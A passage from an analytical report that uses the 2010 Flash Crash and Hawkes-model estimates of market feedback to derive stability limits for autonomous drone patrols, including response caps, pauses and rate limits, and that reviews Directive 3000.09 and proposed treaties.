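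### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff from the futures regulator (CFTC) and the stock-market regulator (SEC) wrote together and released that September.

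Prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shareholdings. The program was designed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute, bought some of the E-mini contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

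| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| About 2:42 | The E-mini starts to fall steeply |
| Shortly before 2:45:28 | High-frequency traders quickly sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls further |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level that morning, and the CME's system pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
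| 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, which traded at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |

The E-mini lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before the pause. By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

One feedback loop ran through the number of contracts traded. High-frequency traders hold contracts only briefly, so they quickly passed them among themselves. The CFTC and SEC staff found that this extra trading made the program sell faster, because the program set its pace by trading volume. Suppose each contract it sold led to m contracts of trading in the next minute. The program would then sell another 0.09m contracts, so the loop gain would be 0.09m, which exceeds 1 if m is more than about 11.

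The totals do not show whether m was that high. If the program kept to its 9%, its 35,000 contracts imply total trading of about 390,000, or 11 contracts for each one it sold. But the rule would have produced the same ratio even if nobody had reacted to the program. As with the two patrols at rest, we cannot use the totals to separate a reaction from activity that would have happened anyway.

### What economists dispute

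The CME objected to the emphasis on one seller. According to its reply, which Misunderstood Finance (2010) reposted, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest part of the fall. That weakens the idea that the program pushed prices down by itself. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the program triggered the fall, because most of the activity in a high-gain loop comes from the reactions.

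Others blame high-frequency traders. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, calls their algorithms the primary drivers of the crash. The most detailed study of their trading, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reaches a different conclusion. The researchers had records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before. They picked out accounts that traded all day without building up large holdings, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They then compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in the price.

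The relationship between the two did not change significantly as prices fell. The fastest traders apparently followed the same rules as on the three calmer days, but faced far more selling. Investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, while the high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000. As with the swarms that have a tipping point, watching the market absorb small disturbances would not show how it would respond to a large one.

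The fastest traders' usual rules could have been harmful. Over a few seconds, they tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and they did the opposite only after about ten seconds. On the three calmer days, they made 55% of the sales that used up the last buy orders before a price fell, compared with 34% of all sales to waiting buy orders. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that these traders were quicker to act on out-of-date orders. The researchers make no causal claim, because prices and holdings affect each other.

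In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. Prosecutors accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing large orders without intending to trade, to mislead others about supply. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* quotes the CFTC's allegation that this "directly contributed" to the 2010 Flash Crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea does not establish what caused the crash.

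Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined all the orders in the CME's data, including those that never led to a trade. Sell orders far from the current price built up in the hour before the crash, as the allegation against Sarao implies. But on the days they studied, such orders had almost no effect on later prices, so they consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They find the official explanation consistent with the data, but acknowledge they can't rule out that some programs were watching those distant orders and left the market because of them.

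In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen point to a breakdown of trading between markets. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller in Chicago with buyers elsewhere. Without them, a large seller "only meets local buyers" (Menkveld, 2017). INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices in different markets moved apart just before the crash, and that the stocks where arbitrage failed first also crashed first. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. The order of events fits their explanation, but whatever drove away the arbitrageurs might also have caused the crash.

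These explanations are partly compatible, since some concern the trigger and others the strength of the reactions. In Aldrich and colleagues' simulation, the risk of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up orders to slower investors who trade on a share's underlying value. If that ratio is high enough, many triggers could start a crash, and removing one seller would not make the market safe.

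### Counting triggered events

The *Hawkes model*, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, estimates how much of the activity in a system is a reaction to earlier activity. It treats the record as a series of events, such as price changes, and gives the rate at which new ones occur:

λ(t) = μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the rate of events with outside causes, such as news. The sum runs over all past events, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each event adds nβ to the rate at first, and this contribution fades at the rate β. The *branching ratio* n is the average number of further events that each event triggers over time.

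Those n events trigger n² more, which trigger n³, and so on. If n is below 1, one outside event therefore leads to this many events in all, including itself:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

A fraction n of the events are reactions to earlier ones. At n = 0.95, the trigger makes up 5% of the activity it starts. If n is above 1, a single event can set off an endless cascade.

For two opposing forces, suppose that each event on A's side triggers p events on B's side, each event on B's side triggers q on A's side, and neither side reacts to its own events. If both sides' reactions fade at the same rate, β, the average rates follow:

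dλ_A/dt = β(μ_A + qλ_B − λ_A)

dλ_B/dt = β(μ_B + pλ_A − λ_B)

These are Richardson's equations, with β as the standing-down rate, q and p as the response ratios, and βμ as the standing hostility. According to *Hawkes processes in finance* (Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy, 2015), stability with any number of sides requires the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of response ratios to be below 1. For two sides that eigenvalue is √(pq), which corresponds to n. The loop gain, pq, is n² because a full trip round the loop takes two reactions.

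| Branching ratio, n | Events per outside event | Loop gain between two identical sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.90 |

The last column applies only if each side reacts solely to the other. Suppose each event triggers 0.5 more on the same side and 0.4 on the opposite side, which gives a branching ratio of 0.9. Each side's reactions to itself double its response to the other, from 0.4 to 0.8, so the loop gain is 0.64 rather than 0.9², or 0.81. In a market, a trader who splits a large order into many small ones creates a similar series of related events. A market's n therefore includes more than the reactions of opposing programs to each other.

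### Estimates from 1998 to 2010

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to the E-mini from January 1998 to August 2010. Their events were 24 million changes in the mid-price, the average of the best offers to buy and to sell. The last trade price would have been a poor choice because it jumps between the two offers even when neither changes. They estimated n separately in windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, assuming that μ and n stayed constant within each window.

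The branching ratio was about 0.3 until mid-2000, then rose to 0.6 by late 2002 and 0.7 by the end of 2006. From 2007 it was between 0.7 and 0.8, so more than 70% of price changes were reactions to earlier ones. Filimonov and Sornette link the rise to the growth of automated trading. To check that more frequent price changes alone didn't cause it, they spread each day's changes at random over the day, and the high values disappeared.

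They also compared two days with similar price falls and surges in volume. On 27 April 2010, the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded the debt of Greece and Portugal, and n stayed within its normal range. On 6 May, n rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the bottom of the crash. By the formula above, an outside event then led to 20 price changes instead of about 3.6. If the estimates are right, n distinguished a reaction to news from runaway feedback that looked similar in prices and volume.

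Filimonov and Sornette propose n as a warning sign because by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May it was already above a level that only 5% of readings exceed. But with a reading every five minutes, an alarm set at that level would go off about four times on an average trading day. One correct warning is not enough to show whether the method could predict crashes without many false alarms.

### Is the market always close to the boundary?

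Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud challenged these estimates in 2013. They allowed the effect of an event to fade much more slowly than in the formula above, so that some reactions arrived hours or days later. With this change, they found that n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. On their account, automation sped up the market's reactions without making the market more reactive.

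Short windows can make faster reactions look like stronger ones. Suppose n is always 0.8 but the method counts only reactions within 10 minutes. If reactions take 20 minutes on average and fade exponentially, the method counts 39% of them and gives an n of about 0.3. If they take one minute on average, it counts nearly all of them and gives 0.8. Filimonov and Sornette acknowledge that their windows leave out reactions to earlier events and that their figures are probably too low.

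Longer windows cause the opposite error. Hardiman and Bouchaud later proposed a simpler estimate that needs only the mean and variance of the number of events in many long windows:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

If events never trigger each other and μ is constant, the variance equals the mean and the estimate is zero. Suppose events still never trigger each other, but μ changes so that half of the windows average 50 events and half average 150. The mean is then 100 and the variance is 2,600, so the estimate is 0.80 although the true value is zero. Such changes are realistic, since Filimonov and Sornette found that activity fell by almost half over lunch. In a later reply, they argued that shifts like this, along with outliers in the data, can make n appear near 1 when it is well below 1.

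Bacry and colleagues note that estimates close to 1 are common for financial data, but biased methods could all produce such estimates. The comparison between 27 April and 6 May is somewhat more reliable than the 12-year trend, because the same method gave different results for two similar price falls a few days apart. But a sudden change in μ within a window could have inflated the estimate for 6 May.

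An analyst who used this model for the border patrols would risk the same two errors. A short record can miss slow reactions, while in a record long enough to include calm and tense periods, a change in government orders can look like a reaction to the opponent.

### Trading halts

The CME's system triggered the five-second pause on 6 May automatically. It checks for chains of *stop orders*, which are orders to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next order. If a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, roughly half a per cent, the system stops all trades. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

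The pause interrupted the loop by stopping new trades from triggering further reactions, and it gave buyers time to return. Five seconds is probably too short for most people to decide anything, so the delay itself may have mattered less than the chance to collect orders before matching them.

Many accounts credit the pause with the recovery because one followed the other so closely, but Aldrich and colleagues point to another change at about the same time. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label those reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they did not trust the data and returned when they knew which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and the pause may still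 have been necessary for the correction. With only one crash and nothing to compare it with, the evidence that the pause helped is good but not conclusive.

The pause also covered only the E-mini. More than three minutes after it ended, Accenture's shares fell to one cent because selling continued in the stock market. Regulators and exchanges responded with a pilot scheme for individual shares. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* explains that if a stock in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes.

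A later version of those rules had its hardest test on 24 August 2015, when American shares fell sharply at the opening after losses in China. In a research note, the SEC counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, many of which are funds that hold a basket of shares. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. Arbitrageurs would normally have bought the cheap funds and sold the shares, but repeated halts in many of both made this unreliable. Critics therefore blamed the halts for part of the disorder. Shares were already falling before most of the halts, so the halts did not start the fall, but they could have blocked the trades that would have corrected the funds' prices.

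A halt can thus cut stabilising links as well as dangerous ones. Exchanges also use limits that act before a trade happens. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* describes systems that reject orders if they are too large or too far from the current price. These checks limit each participant's response without cutting the connection between markets.

### AI agents that share a model

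The programs of 2010 mostly followed rules their designers had written. Newer systems can use a general AI model to decide what to do, and many firms may rely on the same model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) mathematically analyse the risk this shared reliance creates. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper presents their own views.

If 100 agents each fail independently on 1% of days, there will practically never be a day when half of them fail. If they share a model with a fault that appears on 1% of days, they all fail on those days, and adding more agents does not help. Nagaraj and Lee then use a version of the Hawkes model to describe how one agent's harmful action can trigger others. Two opposing forces might also share a model or use models trained on similar data, and both could then mistake the same sun glint for an attack.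 For the swarms with a tipping point, a disturbance that reached both sides was more dangerous than one of the same size that reached only one.

They also prove that monitoring and halts cannot reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster while the system is running. The proof assumes that nothing done at that stage can affect when the irreversible action happens, which is close to assuming the conclusion. That assumption fits a missile after launch, but not a swarm that is still arming and can be recalled. Their numbers are illustrative, and they describe fitting the model to real data as the central open problem. The analysis therefore gives a reason to ask whether opposing systems share a source of error, but no estimate of how often AI trading agents set each other off.

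### How far the analogy goes

The flash crash supports the most important premise of the flash-war argument, that rules which work on ordinary days can combine to produce a runaway loop. The crash did not require the fastest traders to malfunction or change their behaviour. Such events recur, and Kirilenko and colleagues mention a similar one in US government bonds in October 2014. The steep part of the 2010 crash lasted minutes rather than milliseconds, so a loop can develop faster than people can understand it, even when they have time to see something is wrong.

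But withdrawal has opposite effects in the two settings. Prices fell further when worried traders left the market because fewer buyers remained, whereas a drone patrol that stands down gives the other less to react to. Markets also attract new buyers when prices fall far below what shares are worth, which helps to explain why the E-mini recovered within half an hour. No similar group of outsiders gains by calming two fully armed patrols.

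A market also has an operator that both sides obey. The CME could stop every E-mini trade at once, whether or not the traders agreed. Hostile states have no such authority above them, so a pause between armed forces would need both sides' cooperation. Exchanges also reversed some of the damage afterwards by cancelling nearly 21,000 trades from 6 May as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR. The damage from a missile strike can't be reversed, and the losses may give the other side a reason to continue.

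Markets also have many more participants. In a market with more than 15,000 accounts, one trader's change of rule usually has little effect on the whole, and an analyst can estimate average reactions from millions of events. With only two forces, a single software update can change the loop gain overnight. Filimonov and Sornette typically had more than 100 price changes in each ten-minute window, whereas two patrols might have only a few serious encounters a year, so testing their software would usually give better estimates of response ratios than fitting a Hawkes model to past incidents.

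## Setting design limits

A government can set limits only on its own automated force, and it has to choose them without knowing how the opposing force will respond. If it caps its own force's response first, the later limits require less sacrifice.

### A cap on the response ratio

The *small-gain condition* suits a loop in which one half is largely unknown. Let r be A's response ratio in a strict sense: the most that A's posture can rise, under any pattern of provocation, per unit of the highest posture it has seen on the other side. Let s be the same number for B, and let c and d be the levels that A and B would reach without provocation. If X and Y are the highest levels the two sides reach in an encounter, then:

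X ≤ rY + c

Y ≤ sX + d

Substituting the second line into the first gives a ceiling on A's posture whenever rs is below 1:

X ≤ (c + rd)/(1 − rs)

The result holds however either side's software works and however long it takes to react, so A's designers need only an upper limit on s, not B's code. If they cap r at 0.5, the loop is stable as long as s is below 2. If A's sensors overestimate B's posture by 30%, A's real ratio is 0.65, and s has to stay below about 1.5.

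| Cap on A's ratio | Opponent's ratio must stay below | The same, if A's sensors over-read by 30% | A's automatic posture against a fully armed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.85 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.10 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.54 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 2.56 | 30% |

The last column shows the military disadvantage of a cap. With a cap of 0.5, A's software arms only half its drones against an opponent that has armed all of its own. Designers can reduce this disadvantage by capping only the automatic response and letting an officer order any further arming.

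A stable loop can still reach an uncomfortably high level. Suppose each side keeps 2% of its drones armed regardless of what the other does, and a persistent fault adds 10 points to A's posture. With A's ratio capped at 0.5, A could have up to 22% of its drones armed against an opponent with a ratio of 0.8, and up to 52% against one with a ratio of 1.5.

The cap can fail if engineers measure the ratio only under steady provocation and miss a stronger response to sudden rises. If the software overshoots, the worst provocation switches on and off in time with the software's swings.

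A force can also exceed a cap that each of its systems meets. If A's drones, air-defence battery and jammers each respond at half the level they detect, and B's software adds the three responses together, A's overall ratio is 1.5.

Buying more drones can make the cap ineffective even if the software stays the same. Suppose both sides have 100 drones, and B arms 1.5 drones for each armed drone it sees. The loop gain is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If A doubles its fleet to 200, each percentage point of A's posture now represents two armed drones, so B arms three in response. The loop gain rises to 1.5, although A's software still passes every test of its cap. Designers can avoid this by stating the cap in drones, or by lowering it as the fleet grows.

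To test the cap, engineers can raise a simulated opponent's ratio from run to run until the pair no longer calms down. If a cap of 0.5 is working, that should happen at a ratio of 2. If it happens at 1.4, A's real ratio against that kind of opponent is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The runs have to be long because instability can develop slowly. With standing-down rates of 1 per second, a disturbance takes 28 seconds to double against an opponent with a ratio of 2.1, so a ten-second run could look safe.

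### Time for a person to act

An opponent with a ratio of 2.4 defeats a cap of 0.5, but only just. Each round multiplies posture by 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, which may be slow enough for a human brake to work. Let G be the growth per round, M the most growth the designers will accept, and H the time a person needs. Growth by a factor of M takes ln M/ln G rounds, so each round must last at least:

H × ln G/ln M

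If G is 1.2, the most growth allowed is tenfold and a person needs 60 seconds, growth reaches the limit after 12.6 rounds, so each round must last at least 4.8 seconds. Without the cap, and with A's ratio at 1, the same opponent would multiply posture by 2.4 per round, and each round would have to last at least 22.8 seconds. The cap therefore cuts the minimum round length by almost four-fifths.

A round includes both sides' reactions, but A controls only its own. A's designers should therefore assume that B reacts instantly and build the full 4.8 seconds into A's delay. An attacking drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 240 metres in that time, and more than a kilometre in 22.8 seconds. The delay should apply only to raising posture, because a delay in standing down can make a stable pair of forces oscillate.

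When the officer does act, a small reduction can be enough. Lowering A's ratio from 0.5 to 0.4 brings the loop gain down to 0.96, though a larger cut would make the exchange die down sooner.

The calculation fails if the alarm reaches the officer late. If it arrives only after posture has tripled, 6.6 rounds remain, and each must last at least 9.1 seconds. The calculation also fails if the 60 seconds is an average. If one officer in 20 takes three minutes or more, a brake that works 19 times out of 20 needs rounds of at least 14.3 seconds. If B jams A's communications, the officer may not be able to act at all, so the software needs a safe response to a lost link.

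Unannounced drills would show most of this. Testers should measure the time from the start of the disturbance until the drones change their behaviour, and designers should set limits that allow for the slow cases. Some drills should include false recommendations, to check that officers don't approve them automatically.

### Dead bands, confirmation, rate limits and automatic return

Designers can set the width of a dead band from the noise. If readings of a patrol at rest have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a band of 8 points filters out nearly all of them. Beyond the band, the software should respond only to the excess, so that a reading of 10 counts as 2. Making the response steeper to compensate for the late start can create a tipping point, so the cap has to apply to the slope beyond the band.

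A confirmation rule should require sensors of different kinds, and it should finish its check before B can react to A's own response.

A rate limit caps how fast posture may rise. If A starts at 10% and its government wants posture to be no higher than 50% when the officer arrives 60 seconds later, the limit is 40/60, or about 0.67 percentage points per second. This guarantee holds at any loop gain because it doesn't depend on the opponent. But it covers only A's posture, and B may be fully armed when the officer arrives.

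Automatic return means a raised posture expires after a set time unless a person renews it, so two swarms do not keep each other engaged indefinitely.

Software that arms quickly and stands down slowly can double its response ratio. Suppose A's target is half of what it detects, and it can arm by 10 points per second but stand down by only 1. If the reading alternates between 0 and 20% every second, it averages 10%, so A should average 5%. Instead, A rises to 10%, falls to 9% and rises again. With the two rates reversed, it would stay between 0 and 1%. Arming slowly and standing down quickly is therefore safer when readings are noisy, but leaves the patrol less ready.

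| Limit | Military price | How it fails | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead band | The software ignores the first small signs of an attack | It resets its baseline every minute, so an opponent can add 7 points a minute unnoticed | Raise the simulated opponent slowly from zero to 100% |
| Confirmation | Later response, or none if the enemy jams one sensor | One fault reaches every sensor | Feed the same false reading to all sensors, then jam one during a simulated attack |
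| Rate limit | A fast attacker meets a half-armed patrol | Each unit obeys its own limit, but the force as a whole rises too fast | Jump the opponent to 100% and record the steepest rise of the whole force |
| Automatic return | The patrol may stand down during a real attack | Every new reading restarts the timer, or officers renew by habit | Hold the opponent high, then make it flicker, and check that A still stands down |

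### A pause

One side can break the loop alone, even though nobody can halt both forces as an exchange halts trading. During a pause, A holds its posture at a fixed level P whatever its sensors detect. A's response ratio is then zero, so the loop gain is 0 × s = 0, however large B's ratio s is. B can still react to P, but it can't rise above sP + d without some other reason, where d is the share B keeps armed in any case. If P is 10%, s is 3 and d is 2%, B stops at 32%.

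This also gives A some evidence about B's intentions. A patrol that is only reacting will level off once its delay has passed, but one carrying out a planned attack may keep rising. The evidence is weaker if B reacts slowly or is responding to a third party. If B's ratio is 10 or more, it will arm every drone either way.

Freezing A's posture stops the growth only until the pause ends, because the pair is still unstable. If A stands down instead, a long enough pause can keep the growth from resuming. Suppose the two swarms with a tipping point at 20% are both engaged at 80%, and A stands down while ignoring B. If A starts reacting again after one second, when A is at 29% and B at 64%, both climb back to 80%. If A starts reacting again after three seconds, when they are at 4% and 14%, both continue down to zero.

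If the attack is real, even a short pause puts the defender at a serious disadvantage at close range. Suppose sides A and B each have 100 drones within firing range of each other, and each drone destroys one opponent every ten seconds. Lanchester's equations predict that if neither side pauses, they destroy each other. If A holds its fire for one second, it loses 10 drones before it starts shooting, and B wins with 44 left. If A waits three seconds, B wins with 71 left, and A would have needed 130 drones to fight to a draw.

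The same pause can have little downside at long range. If A detects drones at 3 kilometres, and they approach at 50 metres per second and can shoot from 1 kilometre, A has 40 seconds before they come within range. Waiting during that time loses A only its head start. Designers could therefore pause the arming and advance of drones outside weapon range, and end the pause if a hit is confirmed.

Whether a pause is worthwhile overall depends on how many alarms are real. Let p be the share of alarms that are real attacks, q the chance that a false alarm would otherwise run away, and L the harm of pausing during a real attack, measured in unnecessary battles. The pause does more good than harm if:

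(1 − p)q > pL

If q is 0.1 and L is 5, the pause is worthwhile as long as fewer than about one alarm in 50 is real. A quiet border easily meets this condition, but an active front would not.

An opponent who knows about the pause can trigger it with a decoy and then attack. Tests should include this opponent and one that attacks just as the pause begins. They should also check that all of A's systems pause, because a battery that keeps reacting would keep the feedback loop running.

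### Simulated opponents that provoke

The simulated opponents should be worse than those A's government expects to meet. They could have ratios up to 4, delays from a tenth of a second to ten seconds, and responses that jump at thresholds. Some should look for weaknesses. For example, engineers could train an opponent solely to make A raise its posture as much as possible with the smallest provocation.

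If 3,000 randomly chosen opponents cause no runaway, fewer than about one in 1,000 opponents of that kind would probably do so. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of opponent the testers left out, and a trained opponent may find a rare weakness much sooner than random trials would. Engineers should also repeat some runs with the limits switched off. If the simulation still produces no runaway, it can't show that the limits work.

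Military tests normally measure whether a weapon performs its mission against an enemy who tries to defeat it. A swarm that arms first and fastest may score well on such a test, even if it starts a battle after every false alarm. To test the limits, engineers have to include encounters in which the right result is no fighting.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains the best-known official rules for these weapons. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not set a cap on the response, a rate limit, a dead band or a timed pause.

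Some of its rules resemble the limits above. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. This is close to an expiry rule, but it covers only the engagement, not the arming and approach before it. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon says that a person must be able to stop it before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". This sets a time budget for human intervention, but doesn't specify the number of seconds or the level of damage.

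The directive also requires tests against "adaptive adversaries" and an analysis of unexpected behaviour. Simulated encounters between two reactive swarms would fit either requirement, but the directive does not specifically require them.

Its definition of an *unintended engagement* leaves a larger gap. The term covers force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets. If two patrols escalate after a gust of wind and shoot at each other's armed drones, each drone may hit the kind of target its commander had in mind. The definition would then not cover the battle, even though nobody intended it.

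Patrols like these could also avoid the senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. A drone that protects its patrol from other drones would qualify if an operator could override it, though the testing rules would still apply. The directive does not cover unarmed drones or cyber operations, but an opponent's software may react to both.

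The directive is stronger on software updates. If a reviewed weapon's algorithms, mission or expected countermeasures change substantially, it must be reviewed again, and testers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, which lets them correct a dangerous response ratio but could also let them raise a safe one.

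The practical effect of the senior review is unclear. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no programme had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review, which the deputy secretary of defense may do in cases of urgent military need. Congress must now by law be told of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. An encounter between two swarms would be over long before that deadline.

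CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest available for comparison. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum reversed several earlier oversight requirements. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the defense secretary what would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement.

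*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the review process into law and require ways for an operator to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how each weapon selected its targets. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply the records of real encounters that analysts lack. The same draft urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Pentagon's budget request proposed a two-thirds cut to the office that would have to check the weapons against adaptive adversaries.

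### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Directive 3000.09 binds only one side. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an agreement between rivals, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement used notifications and shared information to prevent misunderstandings between warships, and Horowitz credits it with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. A version for autonomous systems would encourage states to tell each other about the systems they deploy, and could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

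Such an agreement acts mostly outside the feedback loop, because a message that takes minutes to send and check can't stop a runaway that takes ten seconds. A message could prevent a runaway by announcing a patrol beforehand, so that the other side doesn't mistake it for an attack. It could also help during a pause, when an officer has time to ask whether an approach was an accident, but without a pause the explanation would probably arrive after the fighting.

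Horowitz acknowledges that nobody can see from outside how autonomous a system is, and that it is hard to prove a software fault was really a fault. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. States may also fear that sharing information will reveal their capabilities or help a rival build more reliable weapons.

The small-gain condition suggests an addition to his proposal. Two states could each promise to cap their automatic response at half of what they detect, which would give a loop gain of at most 0.25. Neither could check the other's code, but even if one side secretly used a ratio of 1.5, the loop gain would still be only 0.75. The states could also agree on a minimum distance between patrols, which is much easier to observe than software and gives both sides time to pause.

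### Will the limits last?

Altmann and Sauer expect competition to remove people from quick decisions, and the same reasoning applies to caps and pauses. A three-second pause doesn't change the balance if both sides have one, but a side that pauses alone can lose the battle. Neither side can easily see whether the other has kept its pause, so each has a reason to drop its own.

Recent American decisions add to this concern. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Its mission is to build affordable uncrewed systems rapidly and in large numbers. This is evidence of pressure to field weapons quickly, not to make them react quickly,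 and the reported memo does not order anyone to remove a limit. However, a cap designed for a small fleet could be less effective in a larger one, and a tight schedule leaves less time for tests.

Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for review under Directive 3000.09, gives reasons to expect more caution. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation. The difficulty of validating AI for critical systems has slowed its adoption by the American military. But Horowitz is mainly concerned with nuclear weapons, where caution is most likely because an accident would be so catastrophic, and his argument is weaker for a cheap drone.

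It also works better against malfunctions than against feedback. As in the flash crash, programs that each work as intended can still interact to produce a runaway process. An army that wants its weapons to work will fix the faults it finds, but it may not discover this feedback until two forces meet. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest early on, when enthusiasm leads armed forces to deploy systems before engineers have solved the safety problems. Accidents may then make them more cautious than they need to be. If so, they might adopt strict limits only after the first flash war.

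War games run by CSIS in 2023 offer some support for the optimists. In *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 players with at least ten years' experience in national security managed a crisis with a nuclear rival. Some knew how advanced the rival's AI was and others did not. Knowing made no statistically significant difference to their first-round choices, and most players combined diplomacy or other measures with military ones. CSIS concludes that senior leaders are unlikely to hand over all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis.

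With only 29 players, however, the games could easily have missed a real difference. The rival's moves were also fixed in advance, so feedback between the two sides could not escalate. Players chose from a list over three rounds, at a human pace, so the games tested how leaders behave, not what their drones do in the first ten seconds. Some players did worry that the rival's automated warning systems would misread extra surveillance flights as preparation for an attack.

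Much of the disagreement is about how likely commanders think a real attack is. According to the calculation for the pause, waiting is worthwhile if fewer than about one alarm in 50 is real. In a quiet year, commanders might estimate that one in 1,000 is real and keep the pause for their own safety, whatever the opponent does. In a crisis, they might estimate one in ten and switch the pause off. Both camps could therefore be right at different times, but the limit matters most in a crisis. Players in RAND's war game did change their systems' autonomy during the conflict.

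A cap on the automatic response may last longer than a pause at close range, because an officer can order more drones into the air without removing the cap. Designers could also make a limit hard to change in the field, for instance by requiring two officers and a delay of several hours. That would prevent a hasty change, but the limit would also be hard to remove if a war began.

Supporters of a ban or a binding treaty think internal rules are the wrong instrument. Human Rights Watch (2023) called Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* argues that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. Their concern also applies to the limits in this section, since a cap and a test certificate might reassure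 a government that would otherwise have kept people in control.

If both sides obeyed a ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, the loop would pass through a person on each side before any shot was fired. That would do more than a cap to prevent a flash war, as long as those people had time to judge. The ban might not stop two patrols from arming and closing in automatically unless it also covered those actions.

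The main obstacle to a treaty is getting the major military powers to join. The clinic lists the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom among the countries that invest heavily in autonomous weapons and have resisted a binding treaty in talks since 2014. According to The Cove, a website of the Australian Army, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. A treaty without the main military powers would not change the loops between them. A treaty that included them would need a way to tell an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one, which can look identical from outside. An incidents agreement has the same verification problem, but a cap of 0.5 still protects the side that adopts it from an opponent that cheats moderately.
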